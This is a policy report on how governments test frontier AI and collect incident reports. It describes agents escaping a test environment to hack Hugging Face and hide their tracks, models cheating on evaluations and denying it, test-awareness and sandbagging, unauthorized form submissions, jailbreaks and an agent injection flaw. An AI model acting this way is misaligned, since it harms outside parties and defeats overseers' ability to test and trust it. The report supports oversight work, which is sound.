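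In biology, UK AISI tested whether a model helps untrained people by comparing non-experts who had a model with non-experts who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that those with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus from scratch, and that UK AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory. The institute's internal studies also found that novices with a model could succeed at difficult hands-on lab work. This evidence bears directly on whether the need for laboratory practice still holds would-be attackers back. However, most novices may still fail even with a fivefold increase, and recreating a virus is only one step towards a weapon.

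UK AISI tests safeguards by having its own specialists try to break them. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safety rules on a wide range of harmful requests. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. In February 2026, the institute published an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The time a human expert needs may therefore be a poor guide to how long a safeguard will hold.

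### What the US center has done

In November 2024, the US center published its first evaluation, a joint test with UK AISI of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had supplied before release. The model scored below human experts on questions about biological research, but above them in some cases when it could use bioinformatics software. It completed 36% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. When testers tried jailbreaks, it gave "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The two bodies tested OpenAI's o1 together the following month.

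In November 2024 the US center also set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) task force. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. They supply the knowledge of weapons and threats that a small standards office lacks, while CAISI's staff know how to get the best answer out of a model.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but outsiders can judge few of them, especially since the government halted publication of CAISI's reports in June. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have made findings that companies cannot publish, such as evidence from classified testing that a model is useful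 for weapons work. Readers outside government cannot tell whether CAISI made valuable findings in secret or missed the problems.

### DualChem and the NIST platform

Government testers also need questions that are not in a model's training data. Questions from public tests can end up there, and the model may then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Two projects from 2026 try to solve this with private data, though only one concerns dangerous capabilities.

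DualChem, which the data company Scale AI released in October 2026, measures how models handle chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. Scale built it with CAISSI, which chose the subject. Its 600 questions cover topics such as designing molecules and procedures for making them. The questions are realistic and their purpose is ambiguous, such as how to synthesize a protein, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that they were generally about 50% accurate and that the best reached about 67%.

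More worryingly, the models rated the danger of questions differently than experts did, and they usually answered even when they recognized that the information could be used for harm. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship. Refusing every ambiguous question would make a model useless to honest chemists, so answering was surely the right choice in some cases. DualChem can help officials find weak safeguards, but scores like these don't show how much further a novice would get with a model than without one.

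In July, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for measuring how well AI models do whatever task an organization submits. The organization provides a private dataset for the task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the test in a closed environment so that neither the developers nor their models see the data beforehand. The first three tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none of them tests for dangerous capabilities.

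NIST's testing platform could still become useful for anticipating risks. NIST plans to add more tasks, possibly hundreds, and to handle sensitive but unclassified data. It will publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty. At launch, though, the platform had results from only one model. NIST intends to test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so an urgent security test would need a way to skip the queue.

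### Why a test can understate a risk

The best-measured cause of underestimated capabilities is a token limit that is too low. UK AISI ran the same models with different limits and found that their scores kept rising as the limit increased. About 8% of its short cyber tasks were solved only when a model could use at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of frontier models from about 2 hours to 14, measured by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person.

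Low token limits also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Across the past year's models, UK AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, where an attack visibly works or fails. On a set of healthcare questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

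Old questions can also hide progress. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. They found that many questions in biology tests no longer provide any information about what has changed. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think matter for real-world risk. A single average can combine those gains with results from hundreds of questions that models answered correctly years ago.

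A model that recognizes a test could behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly to hide its skill, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sealed test environment on its research platform. AISI reported that, despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is good evidence that an agent can discover who is testing it, but not that the agent then concealed anything. Concealment is much harder to establish, because a model hiding a skill can get the same score as a model without it.

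Short testing windows make these problems worse. The GPT-6.2 Astra test spanned four days, and a median run of the slower GPT-6 Astra would have taken almost half that time. Testers can run many copies at once, but people still have to read what the agents did, and the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra produced well over 100 hours of activity. A company may also keep improving the model after the test. UK AISI's first pre-release test of Mythos Preview used an earlier version than the one that solved Cooling Tower, so officials who relied only on that result would have thought the model still couldn't solve the industrial simulation.

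Testers who check only the final answer can miss dangerous behavior along the way. This nearly happened in the July 2026 test in which agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The investigation began after UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on July 28, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The score on a hacking task would not have shown whom else the agent had attacked. The institute later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra took similar actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

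Evaluators need to check the steps a model took during a test, because questioning it afterwards is not enough. When UK AISI questioned models that had broken the rules of a test, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the rule-breaking.

### Why a test can overstate a risk

The same rule-breaking can make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI's cyber tasks ask a model to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a particular system. A model that finds the string online, or takes it from the software that runs the test, gets the same score as one that did the hacking. All five models in one study tried something like this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs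 (14.1%) and that Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%.

Those figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and the automated monitor probably missed some. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a result and that, to their knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results they report. UK AISI warns that pressure to work quickly could make such checks difficult. The evaluator METR encountered so much of this behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol that it significantly affected the evaluation.

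Even an honest test score doesn't show that a model could carry out a real attack. An attacker has to get past the safeguards on a public model, find a way into the network and avoid the people defending it. Zero Energy tested little of this. The models' safeguards were off, no human or AI team responded to alarms, and an important Windows protection for passwords was disabled because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organizations use.

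UK AISI also found an error in its own setup, which nobody had caught before the test. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine, so they did not have to break in from outside, although they still had no passwords. The institute plans to fix the error and to test future models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

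Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results should not be read as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. The simulated network may have been better protected than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

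The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that UK AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' skill, since a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could all raise it. But real attacks may succeed less often than the simulated ones did, because real defenders may respond. Officials need to judge both the models' skill and how often real attacks would succeed. The second judgment requires knowledge of actual networks, so it helps that the NCSC worked on the test and interpreted its results.

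Tests in biology resemble real attacks even less. Nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a model could make and release a dangerous virus, so researchers measure harmless tasks that use some of the same skills. Tests of self-replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers, also differ from real conditions. Success rates on UK AISI's tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but the institute judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain new computers and keep access to them.

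### Outside assessors for classified tests

Outsiders could easily discuss some of the limits of Zero Energy because UK AISI published them. They can't do the same for the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued the Trump administration for key documents about its voluntary testing framework, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The administration still declined to hand the documents over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

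In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. No qualified outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model could reach the public before anyone has patched the systems it can attack. If it is too low, officials will spend their limited time on models that pose little new risk.

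Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These are independent organizations that work for a government agency under a long-term agreement. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already do security work for the agencies involved, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares the proposal to FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services.

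Liu concedes that another assessor would require more time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The delay would depend on what the centers checked. If they reviewed the test and its threshold whenever the government changed them, no individual model would have to wait. If they also repeated the tests on each model, they would have to share the developer's access period of at most 30 days. FedRAMP is a discouraging precedent because its approvals have often taken many months.

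A sensible compromise would be for the centers to review the method in advance and recheck only the results close to the threshold, where a mistake is most likely to change the decision. The centers would still be less independent of the government than of the AI companies. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the centers as assessors and already pays them for other work, so contradicting the NSA would mean contradicting part of their main customer.

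## How companies and their staff report incidents to government

Testers mostly look for dangers they have already thought of. Incident reports can alert officials to other dangers because they describe what a model actually did that no one had planned for. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defined incident reporting in slides for a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It is a formal notice that a company sends to a designated authority within a set time after a qualifying event, whereas information sharing is a continuous exchange among many parties.

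### Designing a reporting system

Officials have to define which events count as incidents. Including only deaths and major damage will produce few reports, and those will arrive too late to prevent much, but including every odd action by an AI agent will produce more reports than a small office can review. Grading events by severity helps, because companies can then report serious events immediately and list minor ones every few months.

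It also matters who has to report, because the developer has the model's logs, the victim knows what happened on its own network, and an outside evaluator may notice something both have missed. A single recipient is best in an emergency, so that a company doesn't have to work out which of several agencies to call.

Reporting deadlines are hard to set because they can be counted from when the event happens, when the company discovers it, or when the company understands it, and these dates can be months apart. The Forum warns in its slides against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. One solution is to ask for a brief notice within days and a full account later.

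Confidentiality affects how candid reports are. A frank report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value those details as much as a safety researcher would.

The recipient also needs staff who can question the company, compare the report with earlier ones and warn others at risk. The Forum's slides caution against assuming that a reporting mandate can replace the ability to respond.

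### Why near misses matter

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

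Most AI incidents so far are closer to the United flight's near miss than to the TWA crash. An agent that gets past three barriers and stops at the fourth does no damage, but investigators learn that the first three are weak. Hoefer argues that collecting reports of near misses can show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming behavior in tests rarely leads to harm. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has also recommended extending reporting rules to near misses.

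Reports of near misses are harder to collect than reports of accidents, because there is usually no victim to complain and often only the developer can see what happened. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, since a company that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than a careless one.

### The visa applications

In 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased research model to fill out a practice copy of a visa application from the US State Department's public website. The practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed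 none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on October 8, about five months after the model filed the first one. A rule requiring companies to report within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened that delay by at most about two weeks.

Another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police on July 18. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28, and notified the department in early October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In both cases, Anthropic could have given much earlier warning only if it had searched its logs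 sooner, so a duty to report achieves little without a duty to monitor.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes these events along with others, such as a model exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server. The company judged that they had minimal impact and were much less serious than the intrusions it had disclosed in July and September. It withheld the names of most of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are sensible reasons to withhold the names from the public, but a confidential report to government could include them, so a published report can't replace it. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

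### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was far more serious. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, on the ExploitGym benchmark, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that the agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to get data that would improve their scores. Investigators later found that nearly 700 agents had taken part and had tried to hide what they had done, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

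Hugging Face, the victim, detected and contained the attack and was the first to disclose it publicly. Its notice did not identify the AI company responsible. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its investigation had traced the attack to its own models. It is unclear whether OpenAI told the government privately before then. During that week, federal officials relying on the public notice would have had to consider whether the attack came from a criminal group, a foreign state or a test that had gone wrong.

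Having victims and AI developers report incidents to the same office could help officials find the source of an unexplained attack faster. Staff could check whether the attack's time and method match those of a test that a developer had lost control of. This works only if the developer has noticed the loss of control.

Even after OpenAI's announcement, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in November that the public still hadn't heard the full story of how the agents took over an OpenAI research cluster, and urged Congress to question company staff under oath. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US testing center who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control.

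Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling the models "rogue". Khlaaf argues that they were doing the task OpenAI had set, with the access OpenAI had given them, and that few people understand how limited test environments are. Both views may be partly right, since humans set the goal but did not direct the break-in. A reporting rule should not depend on whether a model went rogue, because a company could delay its report for weeks while staff debated the question.

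CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calculates that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The article counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorized actions at four companies between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. The co-founder counts more than 80, though Mitiga has a commercial interest in such problems and the higher figure depends on what one counts as a separate case. Even if there were only 30 cases, governments should not have to rely on company blogs to learn about them.

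### The federal response

In response to Anthropic's October disclosure, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the new federal task force on AI, wrote that every AI company "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They said the process was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. It also did not define "incident" or give a deadline more exact than "immediately".

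At the task force's first formal meeting on October 15, Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, got the job of building the reporting process. The process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later, Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

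The government had not announced a working process by mid-November. Michael told the task force on November 12 that there had been progress on national standards for reporting, but the administration had announced no mandatory requirements. The task force's recommendations are due in the first half of February 2027. Until then, companies face a firm demand to report incidents, but have no published form, definition or deadline to follow.

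Federal agencies have gone further in defining incidents. On October 16, 2026, NIST (CAISSI's parent agency), the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

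This definition fits both incidents without requiring anyone to decide what the model "wanted". Anthropic meant the model to use a practice form, but the model used a real one. OpenAI asked its agents for a high score but did not direct them to break into another company.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a web page that the agent read. The distinction helps in finding causes, but a company may need days to find out whether an attacker was involved. Officials would do better to ask for a first notice whenever an agent causes a serious breach and classify the event later. Michael's process may do this, since its planned scope includes hacks and jailbreaks.

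The practices give detailed instructions for the hours after an incident. The company should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke any passwords they reached. It should keep the model's weights as evidence, along with time-stamped logs that nobody can alter. The logs should include actions that the company's systems blocked. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting, the company should replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it.

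The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes three practices for reporting incidents. Companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. They should file the reports the law requires, then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since a standard cyber report mostly describes which system was damaged. Companies should also inform the public where appropriate.

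The practices give victims little guidance. The TechRadar article notes that the document is mainly for organizations training or evaluating agents, although none of the outside victims was doing either when an agent reached them. A hospital that finds an unknown agent in its network needs to know whom to call and which records to keep. NIST is working on some of this guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add to its main incident-response guide a part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, which can cause harm even when nobody has broken into the system.

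### Legal duties in California, New York and the European Union

Three laws require some developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report, and its voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines.

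| Rule | Events that trigger a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
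| New York RAISE Act, as amended | "Critical safety incidents", defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
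| EU code of practice | The same events, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cyber breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to violations of the Act |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The visa applications fell far below this threshold, and none of the other rules would have required a report either.

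It is less clear whether the Hugging Face intrusion would have to be reported. Nobody died, so California law would require a report only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Their attempts to cover their tracks suggest they might have. California makes an exception for deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. A cautious lawyer would report the incident, though others could find grounds not to. The EU code covers serious cyber breaches, but the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the models was unreleased.

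These laws mainly require reports of harm, but early warning depends on knowing about the events that come before it. The federal practices cover those earlier events but are voluntary. Lawmakers could require companies to report serious control incidents within days, even if no one was harmed, and collect reports of near misses through a separate confidential channel.

The laws have strengths that the federal process still lacks. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and its emergency office must publish an anonymized summary of them each year from 2027. Large developers must also regularly send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which can cover models they never release. The EU code sensibly has companies send a short first report, update it at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved,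 and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

A company with customers in all three places may have to report one event to several authorities under different definitions. California partly addresses this by letting its emergency office accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own incident reporting, if the federal standard is at least about as strict. If Michael's process met that test, companies could send one report instead of two.

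### Employees as sources

Company reports contain only what managers know and are willing to send. An employee may know of an incident that managers have dismissed, or disagree with how managers described one. Wasil and colleagues want officials to interview AI developers' staff regularly, as agencies in nuclear security and aviation already do in their fields. If officials talk to 40 people every quarter, a manager can't easily tell who raised a concern, which is an advantage over a tip line. But the interviewers would need enough technical knowledge to notice an evasive answer.

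Wasil and colleagues also recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency. Staff on an ordinary police or cyber hotline might not know what to do with a caller who reports that a model has disabled its own monitoring. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reporting violations of the AI Act in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report them. The channel is designed for breaches of law, so it is less suited to a researcher worried about something that breaks no law.

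US whistleblower law has a similar gap, since many protections depend on the employee reporting something illegal and few laws forbid dangerous AI development. SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on what they have done about the concern. An engineer in another role who finds the same danger does not get this specific protection against punishment.

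A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to distinguish reporting from a breach of confidence. On October 9, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

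The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, and outsiders can't judge the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had.

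The case does expose a weakness in SB 53, which does not include private organizations such as METR among the outside recipients it names. A researcher who takes a concern to the evaluator best able to understand it may therefore have less protection than one who takes it to a prosecutor with no technical staff. Legislators could extend protection to researchers who report to approved evaluators, on condition that the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, and Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might win enough votes in the new Congress to override a presidential veto.

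### The aviation precedent

The TWA crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first tried to collect reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA, which has no power over pilots, agreed to run the system instead. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports, and NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns and issue alerts. The system has received more than two million reports.

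The FAA does not use reports filed with NASA to punish the people who file them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was accidental and the pilot has a clean record for the past five years. NASA gets candid reports because pilots benefit from filing them and NASA has no power to punish pilots.

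The Super Intelligence Force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies, and the force plans a committee on law enforcement with the Justice Department. Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" discussion with companies but has also called the government "the cop on the beat". Both roles are legitimate, but a company's lawyers will prepare a report more carefully for an enforcement agency than for a scientific one.

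Other parts of the aviation system would be hard to copy. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a description of an unusual incident might identify the company. Pilots generally know when they have had a close call, whereas Anthropic did not know about the visa applications until it searched its records. The exception for crimes would also matter more, because an agent that breaks into another company's network does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. Confidential reporting therefore suits near misses inside a company better than attacks on outsiders, who need to know what happened to them.

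### The 2022 law on cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred. Operators must also report ransom payments within 24 hours. If a company fails to report, CISA can demand information and then issue a subpoena.

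In return, Congress limited how the reports can be used. Regulators generally can't base an enforcement action on information they obtained only through a report to CISA. Litigants can't use the report itself as evidence, though they can still obtain the underlying facts by other means. The same protections would address much of Hoefer's worry about candor in AI reports.

But the duty could not take effect until CISA wrote a rule defining who must report and which incidents count. Its April 2024 proposal would have covered more than 316,000 organizations, many of which objected to its breadth and cost. Congress set an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, but CISA postponed the rule to May 2026. In November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force was still discussing how to encourage infrastructure operators to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

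An AI law could avoid much of this delay because it would apply to perhaps a dozen developers. Congress could write a first definition and deadline into the statute and let CAISSI revise the technical details. The federal definition of a control incident could be a starting point.

A power company that reports an attack under the cyber law is usually the victim, whereas an AI developer that reports a control incident is admitting that its own product did something wrong, perhaps to a company that could sue. The developer therefore has more reason to stay silent, and if the product did no visible damage, nobody outside the developer may find out. A reporting deadline alone will not solve this problem. Officials also need the right to inspect a developer's logs, and employees need a safe way to tell officials when a report does not match the logs.

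## Sharing threat information between agencies, companies and allies

Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong. Other warning signs appear earlier, but they are scattered across organizations. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service wants a company's model weights, a developer may notice that accounts it banned have moved to a rival, and an allied government may have tested a model that others have not seen. Usually no law requires them to share this information, and each has reasons to keep it private.

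### What governments can tell companies

Developers most need to know who is trying to steal or misuse their models, and how. An agency might send a list of internet addresses that a hacking group uses, or describe how the group gets its members hired. Agencies can also share test results. Executive Order 14409 directs them to share their classified assessments of models' cyber skills with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

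Test findings are fairly easy to share because they don't reveal intelligence sources. In September 2025, OpenAI described two previously unknown flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and does tasks for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

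Warnings based on intelligence are harder to pass on. If an agency learned of a planned theft by reading a foreign service's messages, a detailed warning could reveal that it was reading them. The agency can remove the details that point to the source, but a security team may need them. Or it can limit the briefing to staff with security clearances, but they may not be allowed to tell their engineers why a system needs changing.

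The main civilian channel is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which CISA set up in 2021 to work with companies on planning for and responding to attacks. In January 2025, CISA published a JCDC playbook on how partners can voluntarily share information about AI threats (CISA, 2025). The agency has since lost staff and money. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, blames those losses for a fall in the number of alerts CISA sends. Companies that receive fewer alerts have less reason to share information with the agency.

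### What rival developers tell each other

Someone who wants help with malware can split the work among several companies' models so no single request looks alarming. A developer that bans the person's account stops the misuse of only its own model unless it tells the other companies what to look for.

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share such information. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three kinds of information:

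- weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to break into or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to act on its own.

The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all related to safety or security, including better safeguards, new tests and preparation for incidents. The limit matters because a detailed account of how a model fails can reveal how the company built it. Under the agreement, a rival can use the account to fix the same weakness in its own model, but not to make a better product.

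Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used its members' information-sharing agreement to develop test data for biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The update says members improved their safeguards as a result, but it gives no number of exchanges and no example of an attack that one company stopped because another had warned it. It is reasonable evidence that competitors will share information, though it does little to show how much the sharing helps.

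One large gap is that xAI is not among the six, although the Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership. The other is that governments don't take part. The Forum was still exploring whether and how to include them, so officials learn of a new pattern of abuse only if a member tells them separately.

Including governments could make companies less open. The Forum warns that members will limit what they share if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. Lawmakers could address this by requiring companies to report their own serious incidents, however they learn of them, without creating a new duty to report incidents they hear about at rivals.

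Antitrust law is another worry, because competitors who meet to discuss safety could also agree to delay products or keep others out of the market. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Existing policy partly supports him. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but their statement did not cover biological risk or loss of control. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would cover both, along with cyber threats and attempts by Chinese companies to extract American models' abilities.

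### The proposed center for AI

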